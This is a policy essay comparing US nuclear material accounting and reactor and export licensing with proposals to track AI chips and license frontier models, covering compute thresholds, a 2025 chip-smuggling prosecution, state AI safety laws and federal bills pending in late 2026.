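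These rules protected the government as an owner of valuable property. Hollingsworth told Congress that the AEC checked the balances of companies on fixed-price contracts to make sure they paid for their losses, and that it learned about possible diversion only incidentally. At the AEC's price of about $12,000 per kilogram of uranium-235, a significant quantity cost $300,000. That bill might lead a careful manufacturer to repair its filters, but it would hardly deter a foreign government that wanted a bomb.

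The General Accounting Office traced the trouble at Apollo to this policy. AEC surveys had repeatedly found weaknesses in NUMEC's records, but the AEC mostly responded with encouragement and suggestions. The auditors thought the AEC should have considered stationing an inspector at the plant. Even in 1967, the AEC had to postpone checking a new inventory because about half of NUMEC's uranium was in scrap, which is hard to measure.

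In May 1966 the AEC decided to rely more on firm requirements, and in August its chairman convened an outside panel to review safeguards on nuclear material at home and abroad (Lumb, *AEC Safeguards Committee Activities*, 1967). In January 1967 the AEC approved rules requiring certain licensees to submit written accounting procedures and take a physical inventory at least once a year. Two years later it asked for heavier criminal penalties for diversion and the power to fine licensees, according to the hearing record in *AEC Omnibus Legislation* (U.S. Congress, 1969).

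The AEC had also required transfer and stock reports only for government-owned material. After Congress allowed private ownership in 1964, the agency had to draft changes to extend those reports to privately owned material. In a separate review, the General Accounting Office warned that the risk of theft or loss rises with the quantity of material and the number of organisations that hold it.

The nuclear system does not appear to have been strict from the start. The statutes of 1946 and 1954 gave the AEC ample authority over domestic material, but the agency did not require private companies to carry out regular physical counts until 1967. Gilinsky and Mattson report that NUMEC also sent sizeable nuclear shipments to Israel that the AEC did not check at the time. An export licence gave little protection against a dishonest exporter when the plant kept poor records and nobody inspected the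 cargo.

### What a chip count can measure

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes the analogy between uranium and compute as suggestive but imperfect. Both are measurable and expensive to produce, but compute has a more concentrated supply chain. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the main international nuclear control list, whereas some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. The paper suggests tracking chips from the factory to the data centre with serial numbers, tamper-proofing and inspections, as in nuclear accounting.

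Counting chips is also simpler than weighing uranium, because chips are discrete objects that do not dissolve or collect in filters. Chips break and owners scrap them, but an inspector can ask to see the remains. A company with a good register should be able to account for all of its chips, and it would need to explain a shortage of even fifty.

Finding undeclared chips is harder. They emit no radiation, so border guards cannot detect them as they might detect nuclear material, and inspectors cannot use radiation to verify what a container holds. Power use and heat do reveal a large data centre. But electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

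Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing. It takes in data and produces a model. Nuclear inspectors count centrifuges to estimate "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one bomb. A count of chips likewise gives an owner's capacity for training. To learn how the owner has used that capacity, a regulator must also measure the computation the chips have done.

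Customers can use chips remotely, so a cloud company in Virginia could account for every one of its chips while a customer overseas trains a model on them. Uranium is useful only to someone with physical access to it, so nuclear accountants can concentrate on possession and movement. A compute regulator would also need records of who rented the chips, for how long and, ideally, for what purpose.

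Cloud companies already keep some of those records, logging chip-hours, chip types and network use for billing. Software can use such signals to identify AI training with about 95 per cent accuracy, according to Ansari, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Nvidia's H100 has counters that track its operations, but they were designed for debugging, and firmware can access them. Governments with compute thresholds have relied on developers to report their own figures honestly, with no independent technical check, much as the AEC's rules relied on honesty in 1955.

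Purpose-built meters on the chips could help. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the new chips would then take another four years to become widespread. He argues that the meters need only be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces an inspector can find. The IAEA's seals work this way, and the standard is more realistic than requiring a chip that no government could break into.

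Chips also lose their importance faster than uranium does. Uranium enriched in 1965 would still work in a bomb today, but a data centre's chips fall behind within a few years. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China on the same day that the Justice Department announced it had broken up a ring smuggling H100s and H200s. Officials would need to remove old chips from a register regularly, or they would spend their time tracking obsolete equipment.

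Trained models are even harder to control, because anyone who obtains the weights can copy them. Sastry and colleagues observe that knowledge of bomb design also spreads, but that it has often not been enough to build a bomb, because a country still needs the fissile material. A chip register can help a government find a training run before it finishes, but not recall the weights afterwards.

### A threshold that moves

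Suppose a regulator wants to know about any training run of 10^26 FLOP. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second at a precision common in training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume 40 per cent utilisation. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, each chip performs:

989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.08 × 10^21 FLOP

Dividing 10^26 by this figure gives about 32,500 chips. They would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and fill a large data centre, so a regulator could probably find them.

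Suppose better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. The table shows how many H100s the same 90-day job would then need at two assumed rates of improvement.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 32,500 | 10,800 | 3,600 |
| 6 times | 32,500 | 5,400 | 900 |

After two years, a model as capable as the original would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the slower rate and 2.8 × 10^24 at the faster one. Both are well below the threshold. Faster chips would reduce the numbers further.

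Bomb designers can also find ways to use less uranium, but a chain reaction needs a minimum mass, so the IAEA's 25 kg figure can remain useful for decades. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the compute behind a given AI capability. AI Frontiers adds that even a crude first bomb transforms a country's strategic position, while the value of AI increases gradually, so no particular number of chips corresponds to the first bomb.

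Supporters of compute governance reply that the largest runs will still need the largest clusters. A developer with a better algorithm can use it on all of its chips to train a stronger model, so the companies with the most compute should remain ahead. The record so far supports this, since compute for the leading training runs has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari, even as algorithms improved. A regulator who wants to watch the most advanced developers can therefore keep looking for the biggest clusters.

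This reply is stronger for someone who cares about America's lead over China than for someone who fears a particular capability, such as help with making a pathogen. If that capability takes 32,500 chips to produce this year and 900 in two years, it will still be dangerous after the leading companies have moved on. The two concerns also imply opposite changes to the threshold. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European Union's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP as frontier models grow. A regulator trying to control one capability would have to keep lowering the threshold, and would soon be licensing universities and medium-sized companies.

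Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls may delay the spread of a capability without preventing it. They recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year and using the delay to prepare defences. This is a reasonable argument for monitoring the first developers to reach a dangerous capability, but a weaker one for permanent nuclear-style licences, because a company that needs a licence this year may be far behind the frontier by the time its application is processed.

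### Smuggling from inside the United States

Smugglers have already exploited the lack of a domestic count. A December 2025 Department of Justice press release, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, describes a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who pleaded not guilty.

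The Wire China reports from court documents that Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from the computer maker Lenovo. The first order, worth $10.8 million, was for 60 circuit boards, each designed to carry up to eight H100s. Hsu told Lenovo the end user was in the United States, but the buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Lenovo said it had made an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who lied, and the court documents contain no sign that it took part in the scheme.

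BIS had more success with the next order. In February 2025 its agents stopped a shipment in Atlanta, after Hsu had named a company in Thailand as the end user. The ring then moved to warehouses around New York, where, investigators allege, workers covered Nvidia's labels with the invented brand "SANDKYAN" before the chips went to Canada described as "adapters". In May someone told the authorities about pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Some of the chips had come from a different vendor, in Massachusetts. BIS removed the pallets, and a member of the ring who thought thieves had taken them offered an undercover agent a $1 million ransom.

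So export enforcement can sometimes work without a domestic register. It worked here because agents checked one shipment and received a tip about another. But BIS has no record of opening stock or domestic transfers, so it cannot measure what is missing. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2024 compute paper, asked The Wire China how many more such schemes there were. A nuclear regulator can at least measure how much material is unaccounted for, as the AEC did with the 93.8 kg at Apollo.

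Nuclear-style accounting would have made the first purchase harder. Lenovo would have had to check that Hao Global had permission to hold that many chips. Hao Global would have had to sign for them and then include them in its next stock report. If it reported them as exported, BIS could have asked for the export licence. If it claimed to still have them, an inspector could have asked to see them. Inspection is essential because reports alone are not enough, and NUMEC filed reports too.

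A domestic register would do less about chips that leave legally and then change hands abroad. *Demystifying America's Chips War With China*, a Daily Caller News Foundation commentary, describes charges brought in 2026 over about 750 servers, with chips worth nearly $170 million, that the defendants allegedly routed through Thailand to hide their destination. Catching such deception requires checks in the country where the servers were supposedly delivered. Ansari argues that export controls rely on such checks after sale but do not provide them.

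Whether smuggling on this scale matters depends on what the buyers want the chips for. Heim doubts that it could supply the clusters of a hundred thousand or more chips that frontier developers need, but thinks such quantities may reach research institutes or military users. Nvidia, which would bear much of the cost of closer tracking, says that building data centres from smuggled chips is a "nonstarter" and that it does not support or repair restricted products. By the arithmetic above, 7,000 H100s in one well-run cluster would take about 14 months to perform 10^26 FLOP. After two years of threefold annual efficiency gains, the same cluster could reach the same capability in about six and a half weeks.

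A hawk who worries about smuggling therefore has a reason to support some domestic compute oversight. Sellers and large owners would report transfers and stocks of chips, BIS would inspect a sample, and smaller users would be exempt. This would be much less restrictive than requiring a licence to train a model.

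## Licensing at home: reactors, computing clusters and AI models

A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor in the United States must show the NRC that the plant will be safe before building it, and again before starting it up. No federal statute requires an AI company to do anything comparable before it builds a computing cluster, trains a model or releases one. Most of the leading proposals in Congress in late 2026 would make developers publish safety plans and report accidents, and some would let an official halt a model in an emergency, but developers could still proceed without prior approval.

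### How a reactor gets its licence

The traditional procedure, under 10 CFR Part 50, has two stages. A company first applies for a construction permit. Its preliminary safety analysis report describes the site and the design and analyzes possible accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe, to show that the plant would contain its radioactive material. NRC engineers usually send the company several rounds of written questions before writing their own safety evaluation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel whose warning about Fermi 1 the AEC withheld in 1956, reviews the application separately. The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing on a construction permit even if nobody opposes the plant.

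The permit lets the company build, but the company takes the risk that the NRC will later refuse to let it operate the reactor. As it completes the design, it submits a final safety analysis report and applies for an operating licence. That licence includes technical specifications, which set limits on things like pressure and temperature and list the equipment that has to work. If a safety pump fails, for example, the operators typically have a fixed number of hours to repair it or shut the reactor down. The people at the controls need individual licences too.

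Since 1989, a company has also been able to apply for a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. It must then pass agreed inspections and tests before loading fuel.

Under either procedure, the applicant carries the burden of proof. It must give the NRC reasonable assurance that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety, and if the evidence leaves the agency in doubt, the applicant gets no licence. A federal appeals court ruled in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987) that the agency may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may do so when it asks for safety beyond that level.

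After start-up, resident inspectors work at the plant and can go almost anywhere in it. The NRC can amend, suspend or revoke the licence, and its orders can take effect immediately if safety requires. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed closed for about two years. If an owner challenges an order like this at a hearing, the burden of proof is on the NRC's staff, whereas a company applying for a licence has to prove its own case.

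An AI version of the full procedure would require one safety case before training and another before release. The first would be difficult to write because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, whereas engineers can calculate from a reactor's design how it will behave when a pipe breaks. A regulator deciding whether to allow a training run would have to rely mostly on the size of the run, the security of the data centre and the developer's plan for stopping if tests went badly. The release decision is closer to an operating licence, because by then there is a model to test.

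### What nuclear law leaves to the states

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In the leading nuclear case, *Pacific Gas and Electric v. California* (1983), two utilities challenged a 1976 California law. The law barred new reactors until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their high-level waste.

The Supreme Court upheld the law, although it held that only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of reactors. States kept their older powers over electricity, such as deciding whether they needed a new power station, what kind to allow, where to put it and what customers should pay. California said that reactors with nowhere to send their waste might become unexpectedly expensive or have to close, and the Court accepted this as an economic reason for the law. The same law would have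 failed if California had passed it to protect people from radiation. The Court concluded that Congress had left states the authority to allow nuclear power to be "slowed or even stopped for economic reasons".

A year later, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, the Court let a jury award punitive damages under state law over the plutonium contamination of a worker. State courts could therefore make the company pay for radiation harm even though the state could not set radiation rules for the plant.

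Applied to AI, this division would stop California from setting safety standards for models but let it refuse a data centre that strained the grid. A state could therefore slow the growth of compute without regulating AI. The division would also still allow lawsuits. But when Congress took nuclear safety away from the states, it gave the job to a federal regulator that could refuse a licence. A federal AI law that displaced state safety rules and required only reports would give a state worried about accidents much less in return.

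Federal preemption of state nuclear rules also rests on a statute, whereas the Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat some of them as preempted. Alan Butler, director of the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the agency has the power to preempt state AI laws.

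### The reporting rule that never took effect

The federal government came closest to a record of domestic compute with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Biden used his powers under the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to report to the Commerce Department. A company training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to report on the training, its protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. A company that acquired or possessed a large computing cluster had to report the cluster's location and total computing power, even if it had no plans to train a frontier model.

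BIS proposed in September 2024 to turn these duties into regular quarterly reports, which it expected no more than about 15 companies to have to file. A cluster would count if it could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had sufficiently fast connections between its machines. In H100s running at full speed, the threshold works out as follows:

10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 chips

The threshold for reporting a cluster is so high that a company could train a reportable model in 90 days on about 32,500 H100s, a third of the reportable cluster size. The company would have had to report the model to BIS, but not necessarily the chips. The rule also would not have exposed the smuggling scheme run through Hao Global, whose 7,000 chips were far below the threshold. Under the rule, the government would have learned where the biggest clusters were, but it would not have tracked chips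 as they moved between smaller owners.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never issued a final rule. Neither of the order's reporting duties had required anyone to get permission to train a model or own a cluster.

### State laws

Three states had enacted laws on frontier safety plans by August 2026, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants federal rules. California's, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, it mainly requires each large developer to publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The plan must also describe how the developer protects unreleased weights. Developers must report serious incidents, and the attorney general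 can seek fines, but no state official has to approve a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases of AI models that posed certain risks, but the state later amended it, bringing it closer to California's law. Illinois has enacted the third such law, SB 315.

California had earlier considered a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025), the bill would have required developers to build in a way to shut their models down completely, and it would have created new liability for critical harms. Cloud companies would have had to check on customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model, which would have given California some oversight of compute as well as models. *The State of State AI Law* attributes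 the later bills' focus on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

### The federal proposals at the end of 2026

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, when Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* on the continuing argument over state powers. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but with 56 Senate seats they will need some Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto what they pass.

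The White House has opposed mandatory approval. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But ARI claimed in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases without specifying its criteria. If so, developers already face something like a licensing system, but without published standards or a right to a hearing.

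The main proposals differ most over whether a developer must wait.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Permission needed beforehand? | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Training above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for bigger developers | No | Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A very large model, plus high AI revenue or research spending | No | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
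| Cantwell framework | A system capable of catastrophic harm | An independent audit before release | Not specified |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Compute worth over $100 million, plus high revenue | No | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| American AI Security Act | A foundation model covered by Commerce Department rules | Yes, a review by the National Security Agency (NSA) | NSA, before release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training at or above 10^25 FLOP | Development stops until a new department sets rules | The new department |

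#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish a report on its capabilities and risks by the time of release, and must report critical incidents such as stolen weights or loss of control. A developer that also has over $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years must publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly audit. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending, must hire an independent verification organisation to assess their safety continuously.

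The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) licenses only these verifiers. It gives them a reason to be strict, because a verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately safe, unless it pointed out the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But the developer chooses and hires its verifier. The NRC also recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but its inspectors are federal employees, and a plant owner cannot replace a difficult one.

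The FRONTIER safety standard is also looser than the nuclear one. Verifiers must assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, whereas the NRC must secure adequate protection regardless of cost. A very profitable and useful model could therefore pass with a risk that the NRC's approach would rule out.

The Secretary of Commerce's power under the FRONTIER Act to act against an imminent catastrophic risk looks much more like nuclear law. It covers a model's development, release and internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, as NRC staff must justify closing a licensed plant. The Act has an enforcement stage like the one in nuclear regulation, but not the earlier stage in which the company has to prove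 its case.

No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. That would probably appeal to developers if ARI is right about the administration's informal methods.

The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers related to catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its stated targets are the laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate people who use AI, protect minors and enforce their general laws.

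This was already narrower than the bill's discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would also have suspended, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called that draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall as written because of its preemption of state laws (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

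Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The revision would replace the ban on state duties with "floor preemption", under which federal rules displace weaker state laws and leave stronger ones alone. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not published the full text by 29 November. A floor would largely defeat the industry's purpose in seeking a federal law, since companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. Nuclear law gives states less power, because they cannot set their own radiation standards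 for reactors, even stricter ones.

#### Anthropic, Cantwell and the SAFE AI Act

Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill in the autumn. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require testing, public safety plans and regular outside evaluation. The policy framework behind the draft would apply the rules to developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

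On 30 November Amodei outlined considerably stricter rules. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he proposed that companies be required to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally, and that the government be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. An assessment before training would resemble the first stage of a reactor application, though Amodei's proposal was an early outline rather than a bill.

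Under Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before release. MeriTalk's account mentions no agency with the power to halt a model and no rule on state law. The framework is more important than its lack of detail suggests because Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could chair it in the new Congress.

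Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They issued an outline, so the details that matter most for a comparison with licensing still depend on the text of a bill.

#### Proposals that would require permission

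The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, is closer to a licence. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release or after a substantial change. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would then generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release. Gottheimer has also proposed barring Chinese open-weight models from government devices.

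Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a similar condition in 2025, with the Department of Energy doing the testing. Their bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and let the department demand their code, training data and weights, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan is the closest in form to a nuclear licence, because it would apply to the company and last for a fixed term. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that every AI company would need a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and that Congress itself would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more. High-risk systems would also need approval before release. Jayapal has published a framework but not introduced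 a bill, and the framework does not define "AI company".

A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further than licensing. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), it would stop all training and modification of covered systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. It would also permanently ban AI that surpasses people across most fields or could disempower humanity.

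### Regulating chips or regulating models

Several of these proposals use compute to decide who is covered, but nearly all regulate the model. The FRONTIER Act's test for coverage starts with the FLOP used in training, so a cloud company that owned a million chips but trained no models would have no duties under it, although its customers might. The nuclear equivalent would be requiring safety reports from operators of large reactors while keeping no record of who holds the fuel.

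There are scattered exceptions. Biden's order covered clusters, and SB 1047 would have covered cloud companies. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress, led by Republican senator Mitt Romney, would have created a single office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and rented computing. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to reduce the compute available to a model that had escaped control, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. But the developer would carry out the order, and the government would not need to know in advance where the chips were.

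Regulators have good reasons to target models rather than clusters, since most large clusters run harmless work and a model's developer is usually better placed than the cluster's owner to test for dangerous capabilities. But a rule on models depends on developers disclosing them. Someone who trains a model secretly will not publish a safety report on it, and an agency with no list of large clusters has few ways to notice. A rule on models also does nothing about chip smuggling.

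Another difficulty is that officials could not lower the threshold in either bill without Congress. The FRONTIER Act lets them raise its 10^26 figure but not lower it. That suits a law meant to follow the leading developers, but as algorithms improved, developers could reach the same capability with less compute, and the Commerce Department would need new legislation to keep covering it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

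### Would a nuclear-style regulator stifle AI?

Opponents of AI licensing can point to the US nuclear industry, which nearly stopped building reactors. Trump made the case against the NRC in Executive Order 14300 of May 2025. The order says that companies completed 133 of the civilian reactors the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but that only two of those authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation.

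The timing is consistent with the accusation, but other things also changed in the 1970s. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil shock, interest rates rose, and utilities cancelled plants they no longer needed or could not finance. Orders for new reactors had almost stopped before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which led the NRC to tighten its rules again.

Studies attribute a substantial share of the rise in reactor construction costs to regulation, but not all of it. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), Charles Komanoff found that the cost of building a reactor more than doubled between 1971 and 1978, after adjusting for inflation. He attributed much of the increase to new safety requirements, which multiplied as the number of reactors grew and engineers discovered more problems. Companies often had to redesign plants that were already under construction.

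Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues broke down the costs in more detail in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020). They found that over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of this. Workers on recent projects installed material up to 13 times more slowly than the industry had expected. These figures don't fully separate the effects of regulation from those of management, since some of the extra supervisors were there to document compliance with NRC rules.

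Comparisons between countries make it harder to blame licensing itself for rising reactor costs. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that construction costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell in South Korea. South Korea also licenses its reactors, but it built similar designs repeatedly. The study measured "overnight" cost, which excludes interest during construction, so it understates how much slow approvals add to costs.

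The two newest reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, show how much can go wrong after approval. The NRC issued their combined licences in 2012. The second reactor entered service in 2024, about seven years late, and the total cost had more than doubled to over $30 billion. The builders had started with incomplete designs and inexperienced suppliers, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. NRC rules on design changes and documentation added to the delays and extra costs, but a faster licence would not have prevented most of them.

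Congress and Trump have since tried to speed up the NRC. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 cut fees for companies developing advanced reactors and set a 25-month schedule for some new reactors at existing sites. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. Trump's 2025 order went further, requiring a decision on any new reactor within 18 months and a complete revision of the NRC's rules by November 2026. The staff finished their safety review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, about a year and a half after accepting the application and well ahead of the original schedule. Some of these changes bring back the tension that Congress tried to remove in 1974, because they make the safety regulator consider the industry's growth.

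Even 18 months would be far too long for an AI model. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a competitor could match the waiting model with about a fifth of the compute by the time the regulator decided. It also matters whether the developer has to wait before training or before release. If H100 time costs $2 an hour, a developer that left 32,500 chips idle for 60 days while it waited for permission to train would lose about $94 million. A developer waiting for permission to release a finished model could use the chips for other work, but it would still lose revenue and perhaps its lead.

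The objection is therefore strong against copying the NRC's full procedure, but fairly weak against the FRONTIER Act, which makes nobody wait. The American AI Security Act falls in between, because it limits the delay to 60 days and lets a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline. A reactor company must keep its plant shut until the NRC decides, even if the decision is late. Automatic release protects developers from a slow agency, but the review would be of little use if Congress did not give the NSA enough staff to finish on time.

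## Licensing exports: nuclear supply and AI chips

A government can use an export licence to keep a dangerous item from a buyer, or to make the buyer accept conditions in return. American nuclear licensing relied heavily on conditions. Countries that wanted reactor fuel promised not to make bombs with it and let international inspectors check. They had little choice while the United States was almost the only seller. By 1980 it had competitors, and a dispute over fuel for an Indian power station tested how much influence over buyers its licences still gave it.

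### Fuel for Tarapur

General Electric built the Tarapur station, near Bombay, in the 1960s, and the United States agreed to supply its enriched uranium. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a different reactor. Partly in response, Congress added a new export condition in the 1978 Act, which required countries outside the recognised nuclear powers to accept IAEA safeguards at all their peaceful nuclear facilities, including any that used no American material. The condition took effect in March 1980, after a two-year grace period, and India refused it.

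India's agent had two fuel applications pending at the NRC, together covering 39,718 kg of uranium enriched to about 2.7 per cent. That enrichment is far too low for a bomb, so the worry was the plutonium in the used fuel. India already held 200 tons of American-supplied fuel from Tarapur. According to Victor Gilinsky, then one of the five NRC commissioners, that fuel contained more than a ton of plutonium that India could separate, or over a hundred of the IAEA's significant quantities.

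On 16 May 1980 the NRC decided it could not issue the licences. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1980) records a 4–0 vote, and the absent fifth commissioner would have agreed. The State Department had argued that the new condition did not apply, because the agent had filed before a cut-off date in September 1979 and had expected to ship before March 1980. The commissioners answered that Congress had wanted a "guillotine" on a fixed date. The State Department's reading would have let an old application escape the condition for years because officials were slow to process it.

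NRC chairman John Ahearne had voted for an earlier Tarapur shipment in March 1979, when he thought India's government had turned away from nuclear weapons. He changed his mind because Indira Gandhi had since returned as prime minister and had not ruled out more "peaceful" explosions. Even an independent agency applying written criteria had to make political judgments about the buyer.

The commissioners said they could not make the findings the law required, and stressed that they were making no recommendation about the export. The case therefore went to President Carter, who could overrule the NRC on non-proliferation or security grounds, as he had for a shipment to India in 1978.

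Carter did so on 19 June. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, Carter (1980) told Congress that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, India might claim that the Americans had broken their agreement and that it was therefore free to reprocess the used fuel. He said continued supply would keep the inspections at Tarapur going. He also wanted closer ties with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He maintained that the applications fell within the grace period and that his order therefore set no precedent.

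Gilinsky had already objected that the shipment was not urgent, since India had enough fuel to run the station until early 1983. He expected other countries to ask for the same exemption. He also complained that the State Department had announced, before the NRC decided, that the President was prepared to overrule a refusal.

Congress could block the order within sixty days, but only if both chambers disapproved. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sale of A-fuel to India in congressional turndown* reported that the foreign affairs committees of both chambers had already voted against the sale. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the House voted 298 to 98 against the shipment on 18 September, but six days later the Senate let it proceed by 48 votes to 46, after Carter had telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One.

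Carter's main argument was serious, because India might not have kept the promises it made in return for fuel if the supply had been cut off. But this also gave India leverage over its supplier, since a country that can threaten to drop its safeguards when deliveries stop can use the licence condition to press the supplier to keep delivering.

The United States stopped supplying Tarapur soon afterwards. India's agent applied for another batch in September 1981, and the State Department eventually recommended refusal, according to a later NRC letter to the agent. By then France had agreed to provide the fuel under a 1982 arrangement. India kept the inspections at Tarapur but still did not accept them at every other nuclear facility.

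### How the United States lost its hold on enrichment

France could step in because the American near-monopoly on enrichment had ended. In 1974 the United States was the only country enriching uranium for others on a large scale, using three government plants built for the weapons programme. GAO, the congressional audit office, described in 1975 how those plants ran out of capacity.

The AEC had begun in 1973 to require customers to sign contracts of at least ten years, eight years before the first delivery. It gave utilities that needed fuel by mid-1982 until 30 June 1974 to sign. Many did so at the last moment, partly because the oil crisis had made nuclear power more attractive. GAO measured the orders by the size of the power stations that the AEC would have to keep fuelled:

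| | Megawatts |
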